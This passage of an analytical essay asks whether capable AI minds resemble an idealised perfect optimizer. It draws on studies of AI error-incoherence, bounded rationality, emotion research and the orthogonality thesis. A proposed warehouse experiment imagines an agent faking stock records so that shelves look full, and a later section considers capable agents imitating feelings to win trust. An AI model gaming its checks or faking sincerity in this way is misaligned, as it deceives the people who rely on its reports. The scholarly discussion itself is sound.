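These are answers about imaginary situations, and a model can give consistent answers without pursuing anything. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities also resemble one another more closely, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, larger models may just be better at giving answers that go together in their training texts. The 60% result for open questions suggests some connection between the utilities and freer choices, although the model is still only naming a painting, not acting to save it.

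### Do their mistakes point in one direction?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through errors. A capable agent with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas an agent that is merely erratic should go wrong in many ways. They measured the difference by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

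A machine that should cut planks to 100 cm but cuts every one to 103 cm has a squared error of 9. All of that error is bias, so the machine's error-incoherence is 0. If it instead cuts half the planks to 103 cm and half to 97 cm, the squared error is still 9, but the average length is right, so all of the error is variance and the error-incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. For most tasks they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For every task and model, the share of error that came from variance grew as the model reasoned more or took more actions.

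Long reasoning usually means the question is hard, so the study also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median were much more incoherent than the rest, though the two groups were about equally accurate. The length of the reasoning therefore seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the question, but the study did not investigate why.

As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their total error fell in every group of questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as erratic or became more so, though this trend was noisy.

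In one experiment especially close to the idea of a perfect optimizer, researchers trained models of various sizes to copy a simple program that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. In larger models, bias fell much faster than variance. The models learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to keep a steady course towards it.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They link this to co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent. In an earlier survey, he asked some people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. The ones ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, because a university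 may look less coherent than an ant just because it does more things.

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If the plank cutter cuts planks 3 cm too long on average, with a variance of 1, its error is 9 + 1 = 10 and its error-incoherence is 10%. A better cutter, closer to perfection, cuts them 0.5 cm too long on average, with a variance of 0.64. Its error is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, but its error-incoherence is 72%. The perfect optimizer has no error, so its error-incoherence is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

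The tasks also had agreed right answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think that training had aimed the models at anything very different from those answers. They worry about cases where training does aim models at something else. They expect variance, and any bias relative to the training goal, to approach zero as models become more capable. Only the gap between the training goal and what people intended would remain. Such an agent would achieve the wrong goal almost perfectly, so their warning agrees with the view that capable minds approach the ideal.

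In practice, a system may never get close to the ideal, because people give more capable systems longer tasks, which bring the variance back. Averaging several attempts reduces it. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so four answers had about a quarter of the variance of one. But averaging isn't possible when an agent's actions are irreversible, such as sending an email or demolishing a wall.

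The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues pooled many answers to find a model's overall tendency, while Hägele and colleagues measured the variation that pooling hides. As a model grows, its overall tendencies could become more orderly even if it still behaves erratically on any one long task. Both groups tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

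### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would have to test whether preferences predict behavior over long periods. Researchers could ask systems of increasing capability to each run a simulated warehouse for several months. They would first offer each system many small choices between two options, allowing it to decline both, and infer as much of a ranking as they could. Slightly improving one option in close pairs would show where the ranking has gaps. They would then use the ranking to predict the warehouse's state at the end of each run, before seeing it, and repeat the runs from several starting points.

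If capable minds come to resemble the perfect optimizer, these predictions should become more accurate as the systems improve. Even failed runs should tend to end in the same few states near the top of the ranking. If capable minds remain erratic, failed runs should end in many different states, and a forecaster who knows a system's preferences should do little better than one who knows only its habits.

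The researchers would need to record where each run ended, not just whether it passed. A system asked to keep the shelves full might alter the stock records so that the shelves look full. If it does this in one run out of fifty, it is probably a stray error, but if it does it in every run from every starting point, it is steadily pursuing a target other than the one it was given. Neither a pass mark nor a fail mark would show this. The tasks would also have to be the same length for every system. Otherwise, the researchers could not tell whether a change in the scatter came from greater capability or from a longer task.

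## The view that it misleads about limited minds

Critics of the perfect optimizer think that intelligence consists mostly of searching, estimating and deciding what to ignore. A chess player, for example, studies openings, learns to recognise dangerous positions and decides how long to think about each move because she cannot see to the end of the game. A player who knew every fact and every logical consequence of the facts would do none of this. If the critics are right, the comparison with friction fails, because a mind without limits would have nothing to think about, whereas a ball still rolls on a frictionless plane.

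### The cost of finding the best option

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Herbert Simon recalled a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in the 1930s. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, yet they kept disagreeing about how to divide the money between maintenance and supervising children's play. Economics textbooks advised comparing what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody could calculate that. The public works administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where adults helped children to play.

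Two perfect optimizers with the same goal could not have had this disagreement. Simon called behaviour "substantively rational" when it is appropriate to an agent's goals, given the conditions the agent faces. Such behaviour depends only on the agent's goals and surroundings. The definition leaves out what the agent knows and how it pictures the problem, and these caused the disagreement in Milwaukee.

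Simon called his alternative bounded rationality, meaning rational choice by agents with limited knowledge and computing power. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone selling a house, who may have to accept or refuse each offer before she sees the next. Suppose she has three days and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On day 3 she must take whatever she is offered, which is $15,000 on average. On day 2 she should therefore refuse anything below $15,000, so her expected price at the start of that day is ⅓ × 18,000 + ⅔ × 15,000 = $16,000. She should therefore refuse an offer of $15,000 on day 1.

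If each day of waiting costs her $2,000, the same calculation makes waiting on day 1 worth only about $13,300, so she should accept the $15,000. Only the cost of waiting has changed, not the buyers or her preferences.

An economist can treat this cost like any other. George Stigler did so for people buying second-hand cars, who should keep looking until the cost of another search equals the expected gain. Simon objected that this calculation is often harder than the original problem. To find the best price to hold out for, the seller needs to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. He suggested that people instead set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. They raise the standard if good options are easy to find and lower it if they are not. He called this satisficing. Simon's seller settles because the best option is too hard to find,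 unlike the people facing Tucker's genie, who had to settle because there was no best option.

Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, has about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to consider fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

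Some economists replied that their theory needs only to predict well, even if nobody calculates like economic man. It predicts, for example, that people usually buy less of something when its price rises. Simon answered with a result from Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the theory. Becker showed that many irrational ways of choosing lead to the same pattern, because a higher price reduces what people can afford. A correct prediction therefore supports the ideal only if limited minds would have behaved differently.

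### The best program for a given machine

Simon described how limited agents choose, but he did not offer a general theory of how they should be designed. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed one. They wanted to avoid a regress: an agent that stops to work out how long to think is already using up time. They therefore asked which program a designer should install, instead of which action the agent should take. Their two definitions are:

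perfect rationality: f* = arg max(f) V(f, E)

bounded optimality: l* = arg max(l in L) V(l, M, E)

E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability, and V is the average utility the agent achieves in them. The function f can be any rule that links what the agent has observed to what it does, including rules that no computer could follow fast enough. A perfectly rational agent in this sense therefore needs no time to think, though it may not know everything. M is a particular machine, and l must belong to L, the set of programs that M can run.

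A program like Shannon's would choose perfect chess moves but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules.

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must send each letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it can use any of three methods, and a method's "quality" is the average reward for using its answer if the answer arrives in time.

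| Method | Time | Quality | Score if the next letter comes after 6 seconds | Score if it is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Perfect | 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rough method scores higher in both cases. In the last column, it meets the deadline 50% of the time, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the careful method meets the deadline only 30% of the time.

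The best method depends on the machine. If the machine were twice as fast, the careful method would score about 0.46 in the last column and the rough one about 0.38. If it were a hundred times as fast, the perfect method would take 0.6 seconds and score 0.94, higher than both. So for sorting letters, faster machines do come to behave like the ideal. Better hardware seems unlikely to do the same for chess, where the exact method is too slow by a factor of about 10⁵⁰.

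The winning program also need not contain a goal. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and Russell and Subramanian say an agent may or may not represent it. In discussing how a philosophy department chooses its doctoral students, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, and they agree.

Removing limits can even reverse the best behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start, and they defect every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that limited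 players can cooperate almost throughout, provided their memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds. For example, a player too simple to count the rounds cannot plan to defect in the last one.

### Errors that grow

The perfect optimizer knows every fact, so it can foresee everything. A mind that has to measure the world cannot foresee everything in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Simulations are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

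Suppose that an error in a storm's predicted position grows tenfold every two days, and that a forecast is useful until the error reaches 100 km. The forecast then lasts for

T = 2 × log₁₀(100 km ÷ initial error) days

Suppose a forecaster can predict six days ahead with an initial error of 100 metres, and every two additional days require an error ten times smaller. To forecast 18 days ahead, she must reduce the error to a tenth of a millimetre. Making it a million times smaller still, about the width of an atom, adds only 12 days. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any chaotic system. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so she cannot keep improving her measurements indefinitely.

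Greater intelligence can still help in predicting chaotic systems. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next March may know how wet March usually is. In some chaotic systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably. Individual neurons can also behave chaotically. If whole brains do too, which is unsettled, even a very intelligent mind might be unable to predict or manipulate people reliably over long periods.

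A mind that wants a particular result may not need a long forecast. Suppose a girl is balancing a broom upright on her palm, and its tilt grows tenfold every second if she does nothing. To keep it up for a minute without moving her hand, she would have to place it with about 60 extra digits of accuracy. If she instead looks at the broom and moves her hand ten times a second, she only has to correct the growth since her last look, about 26%, however long she keeps the broom up. People handle the weather in a similar way when they take an umbrella instead of forecasting every shower.

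This kind of control works only while the controller can keep observing the system and act on it quickly and strongly enough. It is also harder against an opponent, who can react too and make herself unpredictable by tossing a coin.

Chaos is therefore a weak objection to the claim that capable minds would get most of what they want, but a stronger objection to using the perfect optimizer to predict how they would do it. The perfect optimizer settles the outcome in one step, while a real agent in a chaotic world would have to keep watching what happens and adjusting its actions.

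### One agent or many services

Simon noted that people also cope with their limits by dividing decisions among specialists. He thought this was what large organisations were for. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes how advanced AI could have a similar structure.

Drexler argues that people who study very capable AI have usually imagined it as a mind with a utility function, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He prefers to start with what AI systems do, which is to provide services such as translation. A translation service could become better than any human translator and still have no aim beyond translating the text it is given. If one of the services is developing new services, the collection can eventually cover almost any task and speed up AI research without one agent being in charge, and agents would be just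 one of the many kinds of product it offers.

He adds that a system made up of rational agents need not maximise a utility function. For example, three people might be choosing the colour of a coat for a school uniform. One ranks red first, then blue, then green; another ranks blue first, then green, then red; and the third ranks green first, then red, then blue. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red. The group's preferences form a cycle, like those of the woman who paid to go round in a circle.

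A dealer could exploit the group too, so its members have some reason to agree on a single ranking. Customers may also prefer one agent that does a whole job to a dozen services they have to coordinate. Drexler thinks general-purpose agents offer no compelling advantage, but companies now sell AI agents that carry out fairly long tasks, so there is demand for at least limited ones. He accepts that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers need to study when a collection of services might begin to act like one. His argument shows that a system can have broad abilities without a single goal, but people might still choose to build systems that have one.

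The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had made a related criticism of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2015), which has the same title as Bostrom's book. According to Goertzel, both think of intelligent systems as reward-maximisers. They ask what would happen if an extremely powerful one had a foolish goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, and then treat the answer as a problem with AI in general. He thinks it is only a problem with building AI that way. He also says they argue that terrible outcomes are possible, but then discuss them as if they were likely.

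Goertzel's second point is a fair objection to any forecast that relies on the perfect optimizer alone, because the thought experiment doesn't show which systems people will build. As an alternative, he favours "open-ended intelligence", proposed by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind organises itself and keeps developing along with a changing environment. This describes people quite well, since their aims usually change as they grow up. But it is less convincing than his objection, because a mind whose future aims nobody can predict is not obviously safer than one with a fixed bad goal.

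### A trend and its imagined end

Defenders may answer that capable minds are heading towards the ideal, even if they never reach it. The philosopher of science John Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains why this can be misleading by distinguishing a property that a series of systems approaches from a property of the imagined system at the end of the series.

Suppose someone stretches a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The ratio of the capsule's surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good guide to very long capsules.

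Now suppose she stretches the ball into a longer and longer ellipsoid. Its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape at the end of this series is the same infinite cylinder, which has a ratio of 2. The cylinder is a poor guide to ellipsoids, however long they are, because it doesn't narrow towards its ends as every finite ellipsoid does. In other cases there is no final system. A ball can keep growing, but there is no infinitely large ball, because every point in space is a finite distance from the ball's centre.

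Increasingly powerful optimizers can behave like the ellipsoids. If people with longer and longer lives each keep a bottle of EverBetter Wine for as long as possible, they all drink it eventually, and those who live longer get better wine. But an immortal who follows the same rule never drinks it. The number-choosing game is more like the growing ball, since however good a player is, a better one is possible. In the room with ten switches, an increasingly reliable agent approaches the perfect optimizer's result, just as the capsules approach the cylinder.

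A limited mind may still work differently from the perfect optimizer even when its results approach the optimizer's. A chess program generally plays better when it examines more positions, but the perfect optimizer does not need to examine any.

Norton's rule is to trust the finite systems when they conflict with the infinite one. When they agree, he thinks the infinite system is dispensable because the trend already shows everything it does. This argument has less force against the perfect optimizer. As Norton explains in *Infinite Idealizations*, physicists start with properties that depend on the number of components in a system and work out what happens as that number grows. Nobody has a formula for how minds change as they become more capable, so the ideal case may be easier to reason about than the trend. It can suggest what to expect, but someone still has to check whether minds resemble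 the capsules or the ellipsoids.

### Is it enough to be better than people?

Many defenders of the ideal do not need it to be accurate, because they are mainly concerned about minds that are much better than people at getting what they want, and such minds can be far from perfect. A chess program that is efficient only relative to a casual player will still beat that player. Chaos limits people's predictions too, and a forecaster who can predict a storm ten days ahead has four more days to prepare than a rival who can predict it six days ahead. Goertzel himself accepts that minds far above the human level are possible, and agrees with Bostrom that the gap between them and people could be more like that between a person and a mouse than between a genius and a fool.

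This is a good reply for tasks where extra ability makes a difference. Extra ability makes no difference in noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, or in predicting a fair coin toss, where nobody can do better than chance. The reply also depends on which people the mind is compared with. If Drexler is right, people will have very capable AI services of their own, which would narrow the gap.

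Superior ability is also evidence only about who would probably win a conflict, not about whether the more capable mind would have a goal that conflicts with ours or would pursue one goal above everything else. Defenders need separate evidence for those claims, and they cannot get it from the perfect optimizer, which has a single goal only by definition.

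## Whether intelligence can do without drives and emotions

The perfect optimizer has no wants or feelings beyond its goal. This assumption differs from those of unlimited time and knowledge. A chess player would clearly do better with more time, but it is less obvious that she would do better without nerves or ambition. Hunger, fear and gloom often get in people's way, but a mind may also need them.

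### What drives, emotions and moods do

A drive is a want that keeps coming back, such as hunger or the desire for status. An emotion is a state that redirects attention and action, as fear does when a driver sees a child run into the road. A mood lasts longer and is less specific. A man in a gloomy mood expects less of his job, his friends and the weather.

Drives supply goals. Someone who never felt hungry might know where the food was and not bother to fetch it. Drives also control timing. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, treated a drive as growing stronger with the hours since a person last satisfied it, until it passes a threshold and becomes urgent. The less the body can store of what it needs, the faster the drive generally grows. The threshold has to leave enough time to find food before the body's reserves run out.

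A perfect optimizer needs neither drives nor emotions. Someone else supplies its goal, and it meets that goal at once, so it has nothing to schedule. It also has no need to fear its own destruction, though a limited agent may protect itself in order to achieve its goal.

The function of moods is harder to identify, but they may adjust a person's expectations without calculation. A woman who gets three low offers for her house may become gloomy and lower the price she will accept, which is sensible if the market is weak. If this is the function of moods, an agent that already knows every offer would not need them.

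### Emotions as interruptions

Simon was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained in 1963 that computer models of thinking left out three features of human thought: it is part of a person's growth and development, it is closely bound up with feelings, and it nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon left growth and development for another paper and took up the other two. Programs at the time usually pursued a single goal by dividing it into smaller and smaller steps, all of which served that goal. To walk to a distant block, for example, a program would walk one block, cross an intersection, check whether it had arrived, and repeat.

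Simon assumed that people also do only a few things at a time. He estimated that the brain can change only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words, in a tenth of a second. But he did not think a mind of this kind needs emotions just because it has many goals. It can put its goals in a queue, and leave each one when it has succeeded, done well enough, run out of patience or tried everything it knows. It can also build several motives into one goal. For example, a gentleman's goal of having dinner can include using a knife and fork, wearing a dinner jacket and not stealing the food.

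A queue stops working when some needs have deadlines. Suppose a woman spends 40 minutes writing a letter, and at a random moment during that time a pan catches fire in the kitchen. She has two minutes to put it out. If she always finishes one task before starting another, she will reach the pan in time only if the fire starts in the last two minutes of the letter, a chance of 2 in 40, or 5%.

She therefore needs a system that can notice the smoke while she is writing and make her stop. Simon identified this interruption system with much of what people call emotion. Its triggers are unexpected events such as loud noises, bodily needs that have become urgent, and alarming thoughts or memories. An interruption replaces the current goal with a new one and often rouses the body, which Simon assumed produces the feeling. The new behaviour is usually useful, as when a trained soldier hears an aircraft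 and takes cover. It becomes harmful if the trigger keeps interrupting the response too, so that the person never finishes dealing with the danger.

Simon did not consider an agent with unlimited time and attention, but his theory suggests that it would not need interruptions. A perfect optimizer completes everything at once, so it has no unfinished task for an emergency to interrupt. It also foresees every emergency and can prevent any that would matter to its goal.

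Some of Simon's observations about learning fit the inference. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced one can ride and talk with little interruption. A salesman finds customers less stressful as he learns to predict them. But people also learn to notice more signs that deserve an interruption, such as a friend's slight change of tone. Simon therefore made no firm prediction about whether people become more or less emotional with experience, though he thought that emotion in social life typically grows through adolescence and then declines. A mind could become much more capable and still be interrupted more often, even if an all-knowing mind would never be interrupted.

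A limited mind could also be interrupted without feeling any emotion. Simon mentions EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning and could stop its work when a new syllable appeared, though it need not have been startled. He also concedes that his theory probably does not cover emotions that interrupt nothing, such as intense pleasure in music.

### The Iowa gambling task

Interruptions matter most in emergencies. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa claimed more broadly that people need emotion to make good decisions even when they have plenty of time.

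Their best-known patient, E.V.R., had lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, after a tumour. His memory was sound, and he got perfect scores on a standard test of flexible thinking. Yet he repeatedly acted against his own interests, for example by choosing unsuitable friends and business partners, and did not learn from the results (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006, *The somatic marker hypothesis*). Later tests showed that he and similar patients also had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings.

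Damasio proposed that the two problems were connected. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, a bodily reaction, or the brain's representation of one, marks an option as good or bad. A sinking feeling about a potential business partner, for example, lets someone reject him without working through everything that might go wrong. Such markers would be most useful to a limited mind, because they leave fewer options to examine carefully.

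*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game for studying E.V.R.'s problem in the laboratory. Each player received a loan of $2,000 in play money and chose cards one at a time from four decks. Every card won money, but some also carried a penalty. The players did not know the payoffs or that the game would end after 100 cards.

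| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The researchers compared E.V.R. and six patients with similar damage with 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, and moved mostly to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the patients' choices. E.V.R. did not improve when tested again a month later, 24 hours after that, and again after six months.

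After a large loss, the patients avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, but then returned to it. In another version of the game, the penalties came first and the larger rewards later, and the patients again seemed to choose by the immediate result. Bechara and colleagues therefore concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future, rather than greedy for rewards or indifferent to penalties.

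The Iowa group then tested whether good choices come before understanding, in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They repeatedly stopped the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on, and measured the players' sweating through the skin's electrical conductance. Healthy players began to choose better, and to sweat more ahead of risky choices, before they could explain which decks were bad. The patients never developed this anticipatory sweating, and the three who eventually worked out which decks were bad still chose badly.

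### What the players knew

The sweating results seemed to show that emotion guided the healthy players before knowledge did. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the players knew more than they had reported. The original questions were very general, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", so a player with a tentative idea might not have mentioned it.

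Maia and McClelland had 20 students answer those questions as they played and another 20 answer a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one. After 20 cards, most of them could already name a deck that was good by the results they had seen so far. Their answers showed the better strategy more reliably than the cards they chose, perhaps because some were still exploring or taking risks. The two groups played about equally well, so the detailed questions do not seem to have taught the students the game.

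This removes the need to suppose that unconscious feelings guided the players, but it does not rule them out. Maia and McClelland point out that people can give a correct explanation without having used it to choose.

They also offer another explanation of the patients' results. Decks A and B look attractive at first, and one of them pays $100 nine times before its first loss of $1,250. The patients may have formed a habit of choosing these decks and been unable to break it. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy players. This seriously weakens the claim that the patients were blind to the future, especially as the penalty in the original game comes on the same card as the reward.

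The meaning of the sweating is uncertain too. In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest wins and losses. In a version where the good decks had the largest amounts, healthy players sweated more before choosing the good decks, even though they preferred them. The Iowa group replied that bodily reactions can mark good options as well as bad ones. If so, players need some other way to tell whether a reaction marks a good option or a bad one. Maia and McClelland noted that nobody had yet found a bodily signal that distinguished the two.

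Bechara and his colleagues also argued in 2005 that their hypothesis depended only on emotional signals that assist thought, not on unconscious learning. Dunn and colleagues considered this a retreat from earlier claims and thought it made the hypothesis hard to distinguish from its rivals. They called the hypothesis an elegant theory that needed more support.

Later studies of the Iowa gambling task (IGT) have given the somatic marker hypothesis little further support. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 healthy participants. Across 15 of the studies, anticipatory sweating and performance had a correlation of 0.22, so differences in sweating account for about 5% of the variation in performance. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller still, and journals had probably published positive results more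 readily than negative ones. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, found that players' choices improved after they gained knowledge of the game, not after their sweating began to differ between the decks.

The patients remain the most important evidence. Some of them knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, so people must need something more than knowing what is best in order to do it, and damage to this part of the brain can disrupt it. It may be an emotional signal or an ability to abandon old habits. Either way, a person can keep most of what intelligence tests measure and still manage her life badly.

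But these results come from damaging a system that evolved to work as a whole, so they don't show that every mind needs emotions. A mind with a different design might connect knowledge to action without them. The perfect optimizer would not face the problem that the game presents, because it knows the order of the cards. It would do best to start with the decks that lost the patients money. For example, it could take nine $100 cards from the one that starts well and leave the tenth.

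### Sen's rational fool

Other arguments for emotions and motives beyond a single goal come from social life. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment as reasons for caring about other people. If news of torture makes a woman feel ill and she tries to stop it, she is acting from sympathy, and her own welfare improves if she succeeds. She is acting from commitment if the news makes her feel no worse off but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act.

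Economic man can have sympathy, because helping others can be one of his pleasures. Sen complained that economic man has no room for commitment. Economists use one ranking to describe what a person chooses, what she prefers and what is good for her, although these can differ. Sen thought that someone who never distinguished them would be "close to being a social moron". An employer who hired only such people would have to watch them constantly, because they would work carefully only when it benefited them.

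A defender of the perfect optimizer can accept most of this. The optimizer's goal comes from outside and does not have to be selfish. Someone could tell it to stop torture, and it would do so without feeling ill or considering its own welfare. Sen's argument therefore counts more against the assumption that rational agents are selfish than against the idea of optimising.

He also warned against rescuing the theory by defining a person's preference as whatever she chooses. That definition would fit any behaviour and predict nothing, like the utility function for the randomly twitching robot. He suggested that people also rank their own preference rankings, so a man who prefers meat to vegetables may wish he preferred vegetables. This is harder to reconcile with the perfect optimizer, which has one ranking and never considers whether another would be better. That would not make it worse at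 achieving its goal, but it could not decide to change its tastes, as the man can.

### Promises, threats and visible feelings

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can benefit a person even when they lead her to act against her immediate interests. If other people can see that she feels guilt or anger, they have a reason to believe her promises and threats.

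Suppose a baker asks a woman for a loan of £100, which he can turn into £200. He promises to give her £140 of it and keep £60. No court can enforce the promise, and they will never meet again. If he cares only about money, he will keep the whole £200. She knows this, so she refuses, and he gets nothing.

Now suppose he would feel guilty about cheating her, and the guilt would be as bad for him as forfeiting a £150 deposit. Keeping the money would then be worth only £200 − £150 = £50 to him, so he would rather repay her and keep £60. If she can see this, she lends him the money and both end up at least £40 better off.

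People cannot read one another perfectly. Suppose half of all bakers would feel this guilt, the other half would not, and the woman can tell which is which with probability q. If she lends only to bakers who look honest, a fraction q of them will repay her. She therefore expects £140q from each loan of £100, so she should lend only if q is at least 100/140, or about 71%. The average results for the bakers are:

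honest baker: 60q

calculating baker: 200 × (1 − q)

At q = 80%, the honest baker averages £48 and the calculating one £40. At 75%, the honest one averages £45 and the calculating one £50. The honest baker earns more on average only when q is above 200/260, or about 77%. Frank's argument therefore depends on feelings being quite hard to fake, which is why involuntary signs such as blushing matter to it.

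Threats work in a similar way. Suppose it would cost a shopkeeper £80 to recover a stolen £50 umbrella. If a thief knows she cares only about money, he can take it safely. If he knows she has a temper, he expects her to pursue him and leaves it alone. Her temper therefore protects the umbrella, and it costs her money only if a thief fails to notice it.

The calculating baker has other ways to earn trust. If he expects to need more loans, and each repayment makes the next loan possible, he should repay whenever the chance of another loan is at least 70%, because the stream of £60 profits is then worth at least £200. He could also leave a real deposit of £150 with a neighbour. Supporters of logical decision theory would add that if the woman can inspect his reasoning, he should be the kind of agent that repays, because she will lend only to that kind. In each case she trusts him because she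 can see he will repay, and emotion is only one way to show this.

Unlimited power removes the disadvantage in the baker's case. A perfect optimizer that wants £60 does not need a loan, and one that wants to keep an umbrella does not need to frighten thieves. The disadvantage can return if its goal includes having someone else trust it freely and for good reasons. A deposit gives that person no security if the optimizer can take it back without losing anything. Its goal could include keeping its promises, but the woman would need some way to find that out.

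A capable agent with limited power is in a more awkward position, because it may need people's help and also be very good at imitating their feelings. If half of the bakers were perfect actors, the woman could only guess, and q would fall to 50%. She would then lend to nobody, so the actors would gain nothing from their skill and the honest bakers would lose their loans.

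## Whether intelligence can do without moral constraints

The perfect optimizer has no scruples unless its goal calls for them. Anyone can define such an agent, but some philosophers doubt that a real mind could be highly intelligent and stay indifferent to right and wrong, because they think enough intelligence would eventually make it care. Experience is a poor guide, because the most intelligent minds that people have studied for long are all human.

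### The space of possible minds

Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, argued against drawing a single line between things with minds and things without. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote, in a passage that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*. He wanted researchers to compare the many abilities of people, animals and machines, and the designs that produce them.

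Later writers describe a very large space of possible minds. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan includes extraterrestrial minds and minds that could have evolved but never did. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Yampolskiy treats every mind as software and argues that there are infinitely many. But a large space can still have gaps. Sloman later wrote that he expected many sharp breaks in it, so we can't assume that every combination of mental features is possible.

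Human minds occupy very little of the space of possible minds. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different, but their brains had the same layers, the same types of neuron and the same chemical messengers. People exaggerate the difference because they are used to comparing humans only with other humans.

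People also expect human motives in minds that have no reason to have them. Yudkowsky's example is the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have thought of the woman as attractive in herself, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive. Bostrom adds that an alien would at least have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young. A machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay need not care about any of these for their own sake.

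Imagining an optimizer with an arbitrary goal can expose human traits that people wrongly assume every mind has. Suppose someone predicts that an optimizer whose only goal is to count grains of sand will get bored after the first million. Boredom is useful to a person because it moves her on to something more rewarding, but nothing is more rewarding to this optimizer than counting sand. Its goal gives no reason to expect boredom, so the prediction must come from experience of people.

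Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* concludes that a machine that cares only about paperclips would study physics without needing to enjoy it, provided the machine is efficient in the sense described earlier. If a person can see that physics would help it make paperclips, the machine can see this too, so it would not lose out to a more curious rival by ignoring physics.

This method shows which traits a goal requires, but it cannot show that a working mind could do without the others. The patients in the Iowa experiments knew which decks were bad and still chose them, so a mind may depend on a trait for reasons unrelated to its goal.

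### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal.

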